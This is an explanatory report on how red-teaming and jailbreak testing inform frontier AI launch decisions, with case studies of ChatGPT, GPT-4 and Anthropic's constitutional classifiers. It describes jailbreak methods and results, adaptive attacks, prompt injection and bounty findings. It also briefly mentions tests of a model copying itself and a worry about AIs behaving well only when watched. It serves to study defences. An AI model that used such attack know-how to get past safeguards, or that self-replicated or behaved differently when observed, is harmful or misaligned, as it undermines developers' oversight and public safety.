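# How adversarial testing before release should bear on decisions to launch frontier AI models

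## What adversarial testing measures and what a launch decision chooses between

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its time, such as the models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude. The knowledge that makes such a model useful to a pharmacologist or a network administrator can also help someone build a weapon or break into a hospital's computers. Developers therefore add safeguards, meaning any measures they take to stop misuse. Before a release, they also have people and programs attack the model and its safeguards, which is called adversarial testing or red-teaming. A jailbreak is a way of prompting or operating a model that gets past its safeguards.

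By launch day, the developer's testers have found jailbreaks, its engineers have fixed some of them, and nobody believes the list is complete. The developer must decide whether to release the model, to whom, and with which capabilities blocked. How far the test results can guide that decision depends on what the testers attacked, how hard they tried, how much harm the model could do if its safeguards failed, and which decisions the developer can reverse.

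### Layers of protection

Safety training makes the model itself decline harmful requests. Classifiers are separate automated systems that read requests and answers and block the harmful ones. Access limits, such as identity checks, determine who can use the model at all. Monitoring catches patterns of misuse over time and leads to bans, repairs and occasionally a report to the police. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, describe a hypothetical developer that has all of these, pays outsiders who report jailbreaks, and updates its model and classifiers every 24 hours. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* has a name for that upkeep, "maintenance safeguards": measures that keep the other protections working as attackers learn. (The institute, UK AISI for short, is a government body that tests models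 and safeguards.)

The layers have different weaknesses. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, safety training changes a model's surface behaviour but leaves the underlying capability in place. A classifier strict enough to catch most misuse will also block some harmless requests (false positives). Because developers stack the layers so that one can catch what another misses, a test of one layer is a poor guide to the whole. It can overstate the risk, since a classifier may block a jailbreak that works on the bare model. It can also understate the risk, because the forum warns that some weaknesses appear only when parts that work in isolation run together.

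On OpenAI's own set of cyber jailbreak tests, its 2026 model GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large gain in the model's own refusals. A separate test is needed to find out how many of the remaining 8.5% would get past the classifiers, or would lead OpenAI to close the attacker's account.

Bans are especially awkward to test because red-teamers who keep losing their accounts spend less time looking for jailbreaks. Clymer and colleagues suggest keeping accounts open in the main test, but notifying testers whenever the developer would have banned them and adding a time penalty to their score. A separate team works out how long it takes to get around the identity checks, which sets the size of the penalty. Few published results go this far. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*,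 from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, finds that current evaluations mostly cover model-level safeguards and leave gaps around access controls and monitoring. It recommends that developers report results for each major way they offer a model, since the same model can have different safeguards on different platforms.

### What testers count

Suppose a newspaper runs a chatbot that discusses its crosswords but must never give away the answers, and the paper hires testers to try to make it reveal them. If 30 of their 1,000 attempts obtain an answer, the attack success rate is 3%. If a tester needs six hours to find a method that works, the attack effort is six hours. Effort can also be measured in money or number of attempts. A method that gets the answers to only one puzzle is a task-specific jailbreak, while one that works on nearly every puzzle is a universal jailbreak.

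Universal jailbreaks worry testers more, because serious misuse usually takes many questions and whoever finds one can reuse it for each question. The definition of "universal" is partly convention. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, call a jailbreak universal if it succeeds more than 75% of the time in at least one domain of misuse, such as chemical weapons. Clymer and colleagues set a much stricter standard, requiring answers as good as those from a model with no restrictions.

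Attack success rates look precise, and they are hard to compare. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, went through well-cited jailbreak studies and found several ways for the numbers to go wrong:

- The number of tries differs. Huang and colleagues had compared a method that got 392 tries at each request with one that got a single try. More tries mean more successes: the second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs, puts skilled attackers' success at about half when they have ten attempts.
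- The "harmful" requests may be harmless. A set of 160 from Chu and colleagues included a question about how adult websites' subscriptions work. Of its ten requests about political activities, only one clearly broke OpenAI's policy.
- The judge makes mistakes. Most studies use a program to decide whether an attack succeeded. In a worked example, two systems both fail half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on each, yet the measured rates come out at 46% and 60%, because the judge errs in different directions on the two systems.

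Attack effort is closer to what a developer needs to know, since real attackers also have limited time and money. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models up to October 2025, compares two systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known universal jailbreak for biological misuse on one system, while jailbreaking the other took more than seven hours and a new attack. The institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, so recording only whether testers broke each system would have given the same result for both.

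Effort is also an imperfect measure. Xander Davies, who works on these tests at the institute, calls time a "pretty rough metric". It depends on who is attacking and can differ enormously between subjects. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that a single model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. So a system card, the developer's published report on a model's tests and safeguards, can accurately describe strong protection on the same day that people post working jailbreaks online.

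### Four kinds of test

The cheapest test is a fixed set of prompts that testers run against each new model. It is repeatable and good for catching safeguards that have got worse between versions. But it overstates robustness because the prompts stay the same while the defence changes. Developers patch widely circulated attacks, and a defence can get better at stopping known attacks without getting much better at stopping others. An adaptive attacker, by contrast, studies the particular defence and keeps adjusting the attack until something works.

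*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. Most of the defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but for most of them the adaptive attacks raised the rate above 90%. Two of the defences guard against prompt injection, in which a third party plants instructions in material the model reads. A standard fixed set of attacks got through these as little as 1% of the time, and an adaptive search more than 95% of the time. The result is strong evidence against trusting fixed sets of attacks, but much weaker evidence about how much effort it takes to break a developer's full stack of safeguards, because the researchers gave their attackers ample computing power and tested each defence on its own.

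Testing with fixed techniques is still useful as a minimum check, because failing it is strong evidence that a model's safeguards are inadequate. In July 2026, Timm and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI ran 1,000 random combinations of known techniques against four leading models. They found 63 universal jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5, at an average cost of roughly $58 each, and 18 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, at roughly $278 each. They found none for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, even when experts chose the combinations. But they left out every attack that adapts to the target's responses, and they say themselves that passing does not guarantee security, so a pass is only modestly reassuring.

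Expert red-teamers can invent attacks that no list contains, but they are scarce and expensive, and they mostly look where they are told to. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and then ran 22,500 simulated attacks in which only the instructions varied. Attackers did better with very broad or very specific targets than with targets in between. Success rates were higher when the instructions gave examples of harm and lower when they defined harm explicitly. The attackers were AI models, so the size of the effect on human testers is uncertain, though the instructions came from real exercises with people. At a minimum, a report that experts found nothing means little unless readers know what instructions the experts received. In-house teams may also share the blind spots of the colleagues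 who built the safeguards.

Bug bounties pay outsiders to report jailbreaks, which brings in many more people with more unusual ideas. But participants have little reason to look for anything the bounty's rules don't reward. A lack of reports is also hard to interpret, because there may have been nothing to find, or someone may have found a jailbreak and preferred to publish it or sell it elsewhere. For this reason, the hypothetical developer in Clymer and colleagues' paper watches the black market and buys any jailbreak whose price falls to what a novice attacker might pay.

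An automated attacker is a program in which one AI model writes attacks on another, judge models score the answers, and the attacking model tries again. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) uses one, on the grounds that single prompts increasingly fail while attackers who adapt remain a credible threat. These programs can run day and night, but they can miss attacks that their search method doesn't cover, and they inherit their judges' errors. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues wrote that expert humans routinely beat them. Four months later, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A developer whose automated attacker predates that technique may have tested its model against attacks that were too weak.

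### Safeguards off and safeguards on

All of these methods test safeguards, so the testers leave the safeguards on. A capability test measures what the model could do for an attacker without safeguards, so testers typically use a version that answers every request. They want to know the uplift, which *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines as the increase in a user's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already allow. In one such study, the UK AI Security Institute asked people without scientific training to write laboratory protocols for recovering a virus. Those who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol as those who had only the internet.

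The two kinds of test support two different arguments for a release. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls them an inability case (the model cannot do enough harm to matter) and a control case (it could, but the protections are good enough). Developers used to rely on the inability case. By the time AI Lab Watch published *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a commentary on company safety claims, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all said that their most powerful models might have dangerous capabilities in biology.

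Four imaginary models show why a decision needs both results.

| | Experts find a universal jailbreak in ten minutes | Experts need several weeks |
|---|---|---|
| With safeguards off, the model adds little to a search engine | Model A: release is defensible, since the jailbreak yields little that is new | Model B: release is easy to defend, though strict safeguards may cause false positives for no great gain |
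| With safeguards off, the model gives a novice substantial help | Model C: hold it back or restrict it to vetted users | Model D: release may be defensible if monitoring and repairs keep up |

A developer that looked only at red-teaming results would treat A and C alike, and one that looked only at capability would treat C and D alike. Developers also can't infer one result from the other. Using data from a public attack competition, the UK AI Security Institute found almost no correlation between how capable a model is and how well it resists attack (R² = 0.097, where 1 would be a perfect fit). GPT-6 Astra may be an example of Model D. OpenAI (2026) released it broadly although it was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability, and such a release depends heavily on the safeguards.

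Clymer and colleagues try to put both results on one scale. In their method, a developer estimates the risk of large-scale harm without the model, then the risk with an unprotected model, and then how far the second figure falls once attackers must spend time on jailbreaks. If finding a jailbreak takes more time than the model's help would save, most attackers gain nothing from it. The developer then compares the added risk with a threshold it set beforehand. The result is only as reliable as its inputs, and several of those are expert guesses, including how long a would-be attacker will persist.

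### The options at launch

Company rules and some laws narrow the choice, but a developer broadly has six options:

- Hold the model back. The developer can change its mind at any time, and in the meantime everyone goes without the benefits.
- Give it to vetted partners. From April 2026 Anthropic gave a preview of its Mythos model to about 150 organisations, whose users, TechSpot reports, found more than 10,000 critical security flaws in their own systems.
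- Stage the release, starting with a small group under close monitoring and widening access as the safeguards prove themselves.
- Release it with some capabilities blocked. Anthropic did this in June 2026 with Claude Fable 5, which has safeguards against hacking and sensitive biology requests. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), it launched Claude Mythos 5 at the same time, with some safeguards lifted, for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers.
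- Release it fully, so that the public can use all its capabilities on the developer's servers, under general safeguards.
- Publish the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that anyone can run and alter a copy.

With every option except the last, the developer keeps control of the model and can tighten a classifier, close accounts, narrow access or withdraw the model altogether. It cannot recall answers that attackers already have, so even withdrawal undoes only part of a mistake. Still, this control lets a developer launch on incomplete evidence. In Clymer and colleagues' scheme, the red team keeps working after launch, and the developer commits to correcting any rise in risk within about a month, before the risk crosses the threshold.

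The UK AI Security Institute notes that once a developer publishes a model's weights, basic techniques can cheaply remove the model's refusals, users can disable its classifiers, and the developer can no longer patch anything. Tests with the safeguards on therefore have little bearing on whether to publish the weights, and the developer has to decide mainly on what the model can do with the safeguards off.

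## ChatGPT and GPT-4: the first public jailbreaks and three ways to read them

The launches of ChatGPT and GPT-4 started an argument about whether a fast public jailbreak means that the developer tested badly. The argument comes up again whenever someone breaks a new model within hours of its release. The jailbreaks from 2022 and 2023 are weak evidence of how well current safeguards hold, because OpenAI has replaced both models many times since.

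### ChatGPT, November 2022

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview". The company had trained it with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rank a model's answers and further training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. This training taught ChatGPT to refuse many harmful requests. A separate classifier warned users about some unsafe content or blocked it.

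In its launch post, OpenAI (2022) warned that the model would "sometimes respond to harmful instructions" and said it expected the classifier to miss some unsafe content and flag some harmless content. It asked users to report failures and ran a contest with prizes of up to $500 in credits.

By the end of the first day, users had published several ways past the safety training. They got instructions for hotwiring a car and cooking methamphetamine, among other things, although at least one reader doubted that some of the instructions would work. Within days, some of the published prompts no longer worked even when copied word for word, which suggests that OpenAI was already patching.

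For *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, Heaven (2023) interviewed four of the people responsible for it. Before the release, OpenAI staff and outside groups had tried to break the model, and some trusted users had early access. The testers found unwanted outputs, but Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, said that GPT-3.5, the family of models ChatGPT was built from, produced the same things and was already available to software developers. John Schulman, a cofounder, said the team had confirmed that ChatGPT seemed a bit more factual and safer than other models, "according to our limited evaluations", and had gone ahead on that basis.

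So OpenAI was asking whether the new model was worse than those already available. That comparison is reasonable if the older model does little harm, but it doesn't account for the number of users. A model that fails at the same rate as its predecessor will fail far more times in total if tens of millions of people use it, and OpenAI had not expected anything like that many. Agarwal told Heaven that ChatGPT's popularity had turned issues the company already knew about into critical ones.

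### What commentators made of it

A blogger who collected the first jailbreaks on release day thought they showed that the whole approach was futile. The blogger argued that if a model has a capability, someone will find a way to use it, and no amount of training on the model's outputs will remove it. Some readers asked what the approach was futile for. One reply predicted that developers would eventually make models robust enough for practical purposes, and that this would be easier than stopping them from making things up. Four years on, both sides can cite the UK AI Security Institute's results. Its testers kept finding universal jailbreaks, but had to work much harder for some of them.

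A harsher critic guessed that OpenAI had nobody on its team who was really creative about breaking things, let alone as creative as the whole internet. The most detailed reply was that OpenAI almost certainly knew the model could be jailbroken, since its launch post had admitted that the model would sometimes comply with harmful requests and the attacks weren't hard to find. The forbidden information was also available through a web search, so OpenAI had little reason to delay the launch over the jailbreaks.

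To settle such disputes, the critic suggested that the company publish a cryptographic hash of each of its best jailbreaks before a launch. A hash is a short fingerprint that reveals nothing about the text but lets anyone check later that the text existed. OpenAI had done nothing like this, so outsiders had to guess.

An essay from December 2022 argued that the leading AI companies evidently did not know how to control their AIs, because OpenAI badly wanted a chatbot that journalists couldn't embarrass, had used the best techniques available, and had still failed. The essay compared ChatGPT with a story-writing model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had tried to train never to describe violence. Redwood needed about 6,000 examples of bad output to halve the failure rate, and clever prompts still got through. The essayist expected OpenAI to fix its public relations problem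 in much the same way, with the public finding the bad examples for free. The essayist was worried about later systems, which might cause a disaster with a single failure or behave well only while someone was watching.

The jailbreaks are decent evidence for the worry about single failures, because they show how many gaps training leaves. They are much weaker evidence about AIs that misbehave in secret, because a jailbroken chatbot is still following a person's instructions, though not its developer's. Some readers thought the more immediate danger was a person who wanted to kill and had a helpful tool.

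### Three explanations of a fast jailbreak

One explanation is that the developer tested badly. Evidence for this would be a jailbreak that many users found independently within hours, that was of a type already described in public, and that did not appear in the developer's pre-launch notes. For ChatGPT the evidence is mixed. Schulman acknowledged that the company's evaluations were limited, and Heaven reports that the team handled the release no differently from its earlier ones. But nobody has shown that the testers missed the kinds of attack that users published.

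Another reading is that the developer knew of the weakness and accepted it. The best evidence would be a record from before the launch that listed the jailbreaks and the reasons for launching anyway. Later statements are weaker evidence because people can easily misremember what they expected. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team, told Heaven three months after the launch that the company had known jailbreaking was possible. The launch post is better evidence because OpenAI wrote it before the public jailbreaks, but it shows only that the company expected some failures, not how easy they would be to produce. On balance, this reading fits ChatGPT best.

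A large public may also find jailbreaks that a small test team misses, however good the team is. If one session in 20,000 turns up a particular jailbreak, fifty testers who hold 20 sessions each have about a 5% chance of finding it. If a million people then try the model once each, about 50 of them will find it, and only one has to post it. But if one session in 100 turns it up, the same fifty testers will almost certainly find it before launch. The size of the public is therefore a convincing explanation for rare and strange jailbreaks that competent testers had looked hard for, but not for ones that anybody could find in an afternoon.

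Real testers are not interchangeable. In a 2022 study, Anthropic had 324 crowd workers attack its models, but its own researchers, testing informally, found successful types of attack that were missing from the crowd's data. There were only a few of these researchers, but they knew what to look for, so OpenAI's staff could probably have found the simpler ChatGPT jailbreaks too.

More than one of these explanations can be true of the same launch, and telling them apart usually takes records that developers don't publish.

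### GPT-4, March 2023

GPT-4 got much more testing. It finished training in August 2022, and OpenAI began recruiting outside experts that month, about seven months before the launch. More than 50 took part, with backgrounds that included chemistry, nuclear risks, cybersecurity, disinformation and law. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* describes testing in rounds, with the experts trying again as the company added protections. It is less clear how much time the experts had. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a compilation of public statements, lists no access period for them.

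An early version of the model, with minimal safeguards, gave advice on planning attacks and laundering money. On the more serious risks, the experts' findings were mostly reassuring:

- For nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons, testers put the same questions to GPT-4 and to search engines. GPT-4 sometimes saved several hours of research without a loss of accuracy. But many answers were vague or wrong, especially when the task had several steps, and the testers could not get it to design new biochemical substances.
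- In cybersecurity, the model could explain flaws in short pieces of code and draft convincing phishing emails. It was poor at building working attacks.
- The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, tested whether the model could copy itself and gather resources without human help, and found it ineffective at this.

These results did more to justify the launch than the refusals did, because they suggested that a jailbroken GPT-4 would help an attacker only modestly.

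OpenAI used the experts' findings to retrain the model. For example, the early version had fully answered a request for help with making a dangerous chemical, and the launch version refused it. OpenAI also used GPT-4 as a grader that rewarded the model for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. It had workers try to get around the refusals, trained the model on the results, and added new classifiers to its monitoring.

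OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says that GPT-4 answered requests for forbidden content 82% less often than GPT-3.5 did. It also handled sensitive requests, such as those for medical advice, in line with OpenAI's policies 29% more often. Both figures come from OpenAI's own set of prompts, so they are weak evidence of how the model would hold up against attackers who adapt. OpenAI acknowledged that jailbreaks still existed, and in the system card it printed two that worked on the launch version, describing one as among the most effective methods then known.

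OpenAI also disclosed gaps in the testing. It says it ran its internal adversarial testing of the launch version on 10 March 2023, four days before the release, although it had tested similar versions earlier. The Alignment Research Center never had access to the final model, which was better at solving problems and could handle longer texts than the versions it tested. OpenAI built and tested the safeguards mostly in English.

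Alex Albert ran a website that listed jailbreaks for OpenAI's earlier models. In *Report #4*, he describes trying all of them, about 70, on GPT-4 in launch week and judging that only seven still worked well. Most of the others could produce swearing or mildly offensive jokes but failed on anything like instructions for a weapon. Albert had assumed the 82% figure was far too high, but after these tests he decided it was about right.

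But those 70 jailbreaks were a fixed list that people had written for an older model. According to Vice's *The Amateurs Jailbreaking GPT Say They’re Preventing a Closed-Source AI Dystopia*, developers had overridden GPT-4's filters within two days of its release and were getting harmful content, including advice on hacking into someone's computer. OpenAI had closed most of the known holes, but outsiders still found others quickly.

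According to the GPT-4 system card, OpenAI already had working jailbreaks when it launched the model, and it published two of them. The public therefore probably did not find a weakness that the 50 experts had missed. The card is written evidence that OpenAI knew of the weakness in GPT-4 and accepted it, whereas the evidence for ChatGPT is mostly people's recollections.

Some people at a developer may know of a weakness, though, while its board does not. Nathan Labenz, one of the outside testers, found that an early version of GPT-4 would readily help plan a terrorist attack and that a later "safety" version was almost the same. He took these concerns to a member of OpenAI's board. In *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?*, Labenz recounts that the board was unaware of GPT-4's jailbreaks and had not tried the model before its early release. If that is right, the staff who accepted the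 weakness had not told the board responsible for overseeing them.

### Release as a form of testing

OpenAI's general argument for launching models it knew to be breakable was what it called iterative deployment, which meant releasing a model, watching what happened, and using what it learned to improve the next one. Leike told Heaven that it is very difficult to anticipate the real safety problems before a system is in use. Some outside testers agreed at least with that premise, including Heather Frase of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, who tested GPT-4's usefulness to criminals and said that "things behave differently once they're actually in use".

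This argument has some merit. OpenAI used data from ChatGPT's users to make GPT-4 harder to jailbreak, so Albert's seven out of 70 partly reflects what the company had learned from the public. Users also try things that testers don't. Schulman admitted that he had underestimated how much people would probe ChatGPT's politics.

Products change after launch as well. Soon after GPT-4's release, OpenAI added plug-ins that let ChatGPT use other companies' services to book and order things. Dan Hendrycks, another of the outside testers, warned in the Financial Times (2023) that plug-ins could leave humans "out of the loop". No red team could have tested that combination before it existed, though that is at least as good a reason to test again whenever the product changes.

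The main objection to using release as the test is that failures do harm before developers can fix them. That is tolerable when the failure is an offensive joke or a recipe that anyone can look up, but not when the model helps somebody make a pathogen. The December 2022 essayist made the same point, expecting the strategy to work for ChatGPT and perhaps its next few successors, but to stop working with the first system for which one failure would be disastrous.

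Public release is also a biased test. People who jailbreak a model for fun post the results, and the developer can fix what they found. Someone who wants to use a jailbreak for a serious crime has good reason to keep it secret. Developers therefore learn about embarrassing failures from the public, but often not about the failures that matter most. Marketplace's *GPT-4 needs more robust testing, “red team” member says* (2023) reported two weeks after the release that Aviv Ovadya, who also tested GPT-4 before launch, wanted the testing itself to be more robust.

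OpenAI accepted part of this objection at the time. In the system card, it recommended that developers require assurance that a model is safe enough above some "safety critical threshold", and it expected more capable models to need extremely reliable safeguards. It did not specify where the threshold lay or what evidence would count as assurance.

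## Anthropic's classifiers in 2025: private testing, a public challenge and the release of Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with classifiers that block help with biological weapons. In doing so, it gave a partial answer to the question of how much assurance is enough. The company had paid people for months to break earlier versions of the classifiers. It published most of the results, including the failures, so outsiders can check how closely the tests matched the system it launched.

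### How the classifiers work

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence with two classifiers, one for what the user sends and one for what the chatbot writes.

To build the classifiers, the researchers first write a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what is allowed and what is forbidden. The rules on chemical weapons, for example, allow the chatbot to explain high-school chemistry but not to help someone purify a restricted chemical. An AI model that has not been trained to refuse requests then writes many examples of allowed and forbidden requests and answers. Other programs translate and rephrase these examples, or rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks, so that the classifiers learn to recognise a forbidden subject in an unfamiliar form. The researchers train the classifiers on the results, along with ordinary harmless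 requests to keep false positives down. If a new threat appears, they can change the rules and generate new examples without retraining the chatbot.

As the chatbot writes, the output classifier estimates after each word or part of a word how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and it cuts the answer off if the estimate passes a limit. Lowering the limit stops more harmful answers but also blocks more harmless ones, so any claim about how well such a classifier resists attack should come with its false positive rate.

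### The private programme

Anthropic's first large test used a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. About 800 people applied, the company invited 405, and 183 actively took part over two months. Anthropic gave them ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and asked for a single jailbreak that would get all ten answered. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. The company offered up to $15,000 per report and told testers how the system worked.

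Sharma and colleagues estimate that the testers spent about 4,720 hours testing, with a plausible range of roughly 3,200 to 7,400. The testers submitted 113 reports. No report contained answers to all ten questions, although nine contained answers to more than six. When the researchers counted only answers as detailed as an unrestricted model's, no report had more than five.

This result is less impressive than it looks because the prototype also refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, the company's chat service, which is far too much for a commercial product. The test showed that a strict enough classifier is very hard to beat, but not whether that would be true of a usable one.

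One report at first seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a software fault. The system kept sending text for up to 128 tokens (words or parts of words) after the classifier had flagged the answer. Sharma and colleagues did not count the report because the classifier itself had worked. That is fair in a study of classifiers, but an attacker could exploit a fault in any component. The grading, on the other hand, could overstate an attack's success. Long, rambling answers could collect enough points to pass, and the researchers thought many high-scoring answers were much less useful than their scores implied.

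The software developer Simon Willison (2025) was disappointed that Anthropic had made a single universal jailbreak the goal, because he thought a jailbreak for only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. Sharma and colleagues chose that goal because a novice would need help with most of the steps. Their most successful tester got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. Someone with a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step would get through all ten steps of a process less than 1% of the time, if the steps were independent. But Willison's objection holds for a trained chemist who is stuck on one step, and some steps may be much easier to get help with than others. Testers' success varied widely by question, with more than 30 reports containing an answer to the easiest and only four containing an answer to the hardest.

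Anthropic then built a version practical enough to deploy. On 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts, the attack success rate was 86% without classifiers and 4.4% with them. The classifiers raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation required by 23.7%. The 0.38 figure is for a version that covered only chemical weapons. With the prototype's broader rules, the improved method wrongly blocked about 1.74% of traffic. Anthropic had tested the improved classifiers only with automated attacks, as its human red-teamers had targeted the earlier prototype, which could not be deployed.

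### The public challenge

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone try to jailbreak a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by classifiers. Entrants had to get the model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons in a fixed order. Two days in, the company offered $10,000 to the first person to get answers to all eight and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the system held for five days. On the sixth and seventh days, four entrants (one of them a pair) got answers to all eight questions. One had a universal jailbreak and another had a nearly universal one. The other two used jailbreaks that Anthropic did not consider universal under the contest's rules. The company counted more than 300,000 chats, about 3,700 hours of work and 339 participants, a figure that excludes anyone who did not get past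 the first question.

The private programme had taken more hours and produced no universal jailbreak at all. Some of the difference may be luck. If universal jailbreaks turned up at random, once in every 3,700 hours, then 4,720 hours of work would still produce none about 28% of the time. On these numbers alone, the two systems could have been equally strong. But the tests also differed in ways that probably helped the public:

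- **Feedback.** For most of the private programme, testers could submit a report, learn which answers had passed, and try once more. In the public challenge, an automated grader judged attempts as people made them. The entrants who reached the sixth question needed at least 40 rounds of feedback to pass it. A person trying to build a real weapon has no such grader and would have to test the instructions in a laboratory.
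- **Persistence.** The four successful entrants each spent at least 33 hours, and 50 on average. The private testers averaged about 26 hours. Some of them must have spent far longer, but a typical one gave up before the fastest public winner had finished.
- **The classifiers.** The public version covered one kind of weapon instead of four. If Anthropic had also made it less strict than a prototype that refused 44% of traffic, which seems likely, attackers had more room.

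The challenge was also easier in one respect than attacking a live product. Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas on a live product it could have investigated users who repeatedly triggered them and fixed the weaknesses those users found.

The most useful measure of the challenge is the 33 to 50 hours that skilled and motivated people needed to beat it with the help of a grader. "Broken in six days" and "held for thousands of hours" are both accurate descriptions, but not very useful ones. ChatGPT's first users published several jailbreaks in less than a day, though for requests that were mostly less dangerous.

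### What ASL-3 required

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* sets rules for deciding which protections a model needs. One threshold is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical education obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model that reaches this threshold needs AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which consist of a deployment standard meant to prevent misuse and a security standard meant to stop outsiders from stealing the model's weights. Anthropic had released all its models before Claude Opus 4 under the weaker ASL-2, which relied heavily on training the model to refuse harmful requests.

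On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 as a precaution, though it had not established that the model needed it. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on some tests related to these weapons, and that some outside testers found it different in kind from any model they had tried. The company was still evaluating the model and could not rule out that it had crossed the threshold, so it applied the stricter standard and kept the option of removing it later. It decided that the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 could be released under ASL-2.

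One of the deployment standard's seven criteria covers red-teaming. Tests must show that attackers with realistic resources are "highly unlikely to be able to consistently elicit" information that would greatly increase their ability to cause a catastrophe. According to a footnote, the criterion does not specify a number of hours or a pass mark, because the right pass mark depends on how good the company's monitoring and repairs are. That reason is sensible, but the lack of a fixed pass mark makes it hard to say what result would have stopped the launch.

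Anthropic interpreted the standard as requiring "significant obstacles" on the most likely paths to harm, on the grounds that nobody can yet reliably quantify the risk. The company acknowledged that a stricter reading could require more.

On 14 May, eight days before the launch, Anthropic also revised the policy's security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic called the revision minor, and it had no bearing on jailbreaks. But it shows that a company that sets its own release criteria can change them shortly before it has to meet them.

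### How the tests entered the decision

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) sets out the company's case that its protections were good enough. The public challenge takes up more of the evidence than any other test, but the report acknowledges the challenge's limits. The Opus 4 classifiers might be weaker than the ones in the challenge, because they were smaller and Anthropic had aimed for fewer false positives. They also covered only biological weapons at launch, while contestants had attacked classifiers for chemical weapons.

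So the most impressive evidence from human testers came from a different system covering a different subject. Anthropic addressed this difference in several ways. It applied known jailbreak techniques to 25 biology questions to make 10,000 prompts, and the launch candidate blocked 99.7% of them. It also replayed attacks that had worked in earlier external testing, of which the candidate blocked 98.3%, compared with 93.1% for the prototype that had withstood the private programme. Both tests used fixed sets of attacks, so they provide little evidence of how the new classifiers would handle unfamiliar attacks.

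People also attacked the new classifiers directly. Anthropic (2025) ran an invitation-only bounty that ended on 18 May, four days before the launch. In the bounty, the classifiers guarded an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. The UK AI Security Institute and CAISI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing body, evaluated several versions before deployment, according to Anthropic. The public version of the safeguards report gives the least detail about these tests, although they were the closest to the product. The bounty and other red-teaming found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, and Anthropic wrote that it had a remedy for each.

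Anthropic also tested whether a jailbreak would help a novice. It split 24 people with a scientific education, but no experience in biology, into three equal groups and asked them to plan how to acquire an infectious virus. One group had only the internet, another had a model with no safeguards, and the third had a safeguarded model and a jailbreak developed by an expert. The group with the unrestricted model did significantly better than the other two. The jailbreak group did about as well as the internet-only group, even though Anthropic gave the jailbreak group an extra day because of technical problems.

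That result comes from one jailbreak and groups of eight people, which is too little to show that universal jailbreaks are generally much less alarming than they sound. Anthropic itself warned against assuming that other jailbreaks would be as harmless, and later tests support the warning. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured how two jailbreaks affected Claude Opus 4's score on a set of hard science questions. The score fell from 74% to 32% with one jailbreak and to 49% with the other. An attacker who kept looking could probably find one that lowered the score less.

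Much of the case for release depended on Anthropic's ability to fix its classifiers after new attacks were found. In a trial on old red-teaming data, Anthropic retrained a classifier on variations of the earlier attacks, and the success rate of the later attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%. Building the new classifier took under an hour and evaluating it took one or two more, though deploying it could take days. Retraining also increased the share of questions wrongly blocked in one set of advanced biology problems, from 17.9% to 21.5%.

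From all this, Anthropic forecast that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available for "1 day out of 5–10, or less". The upper end of that range is more than 70 days a year. Anthropic thought this tolerable because a novice would need help for weeks or months, and a jailbreak that stops working after a few days would not provide that.

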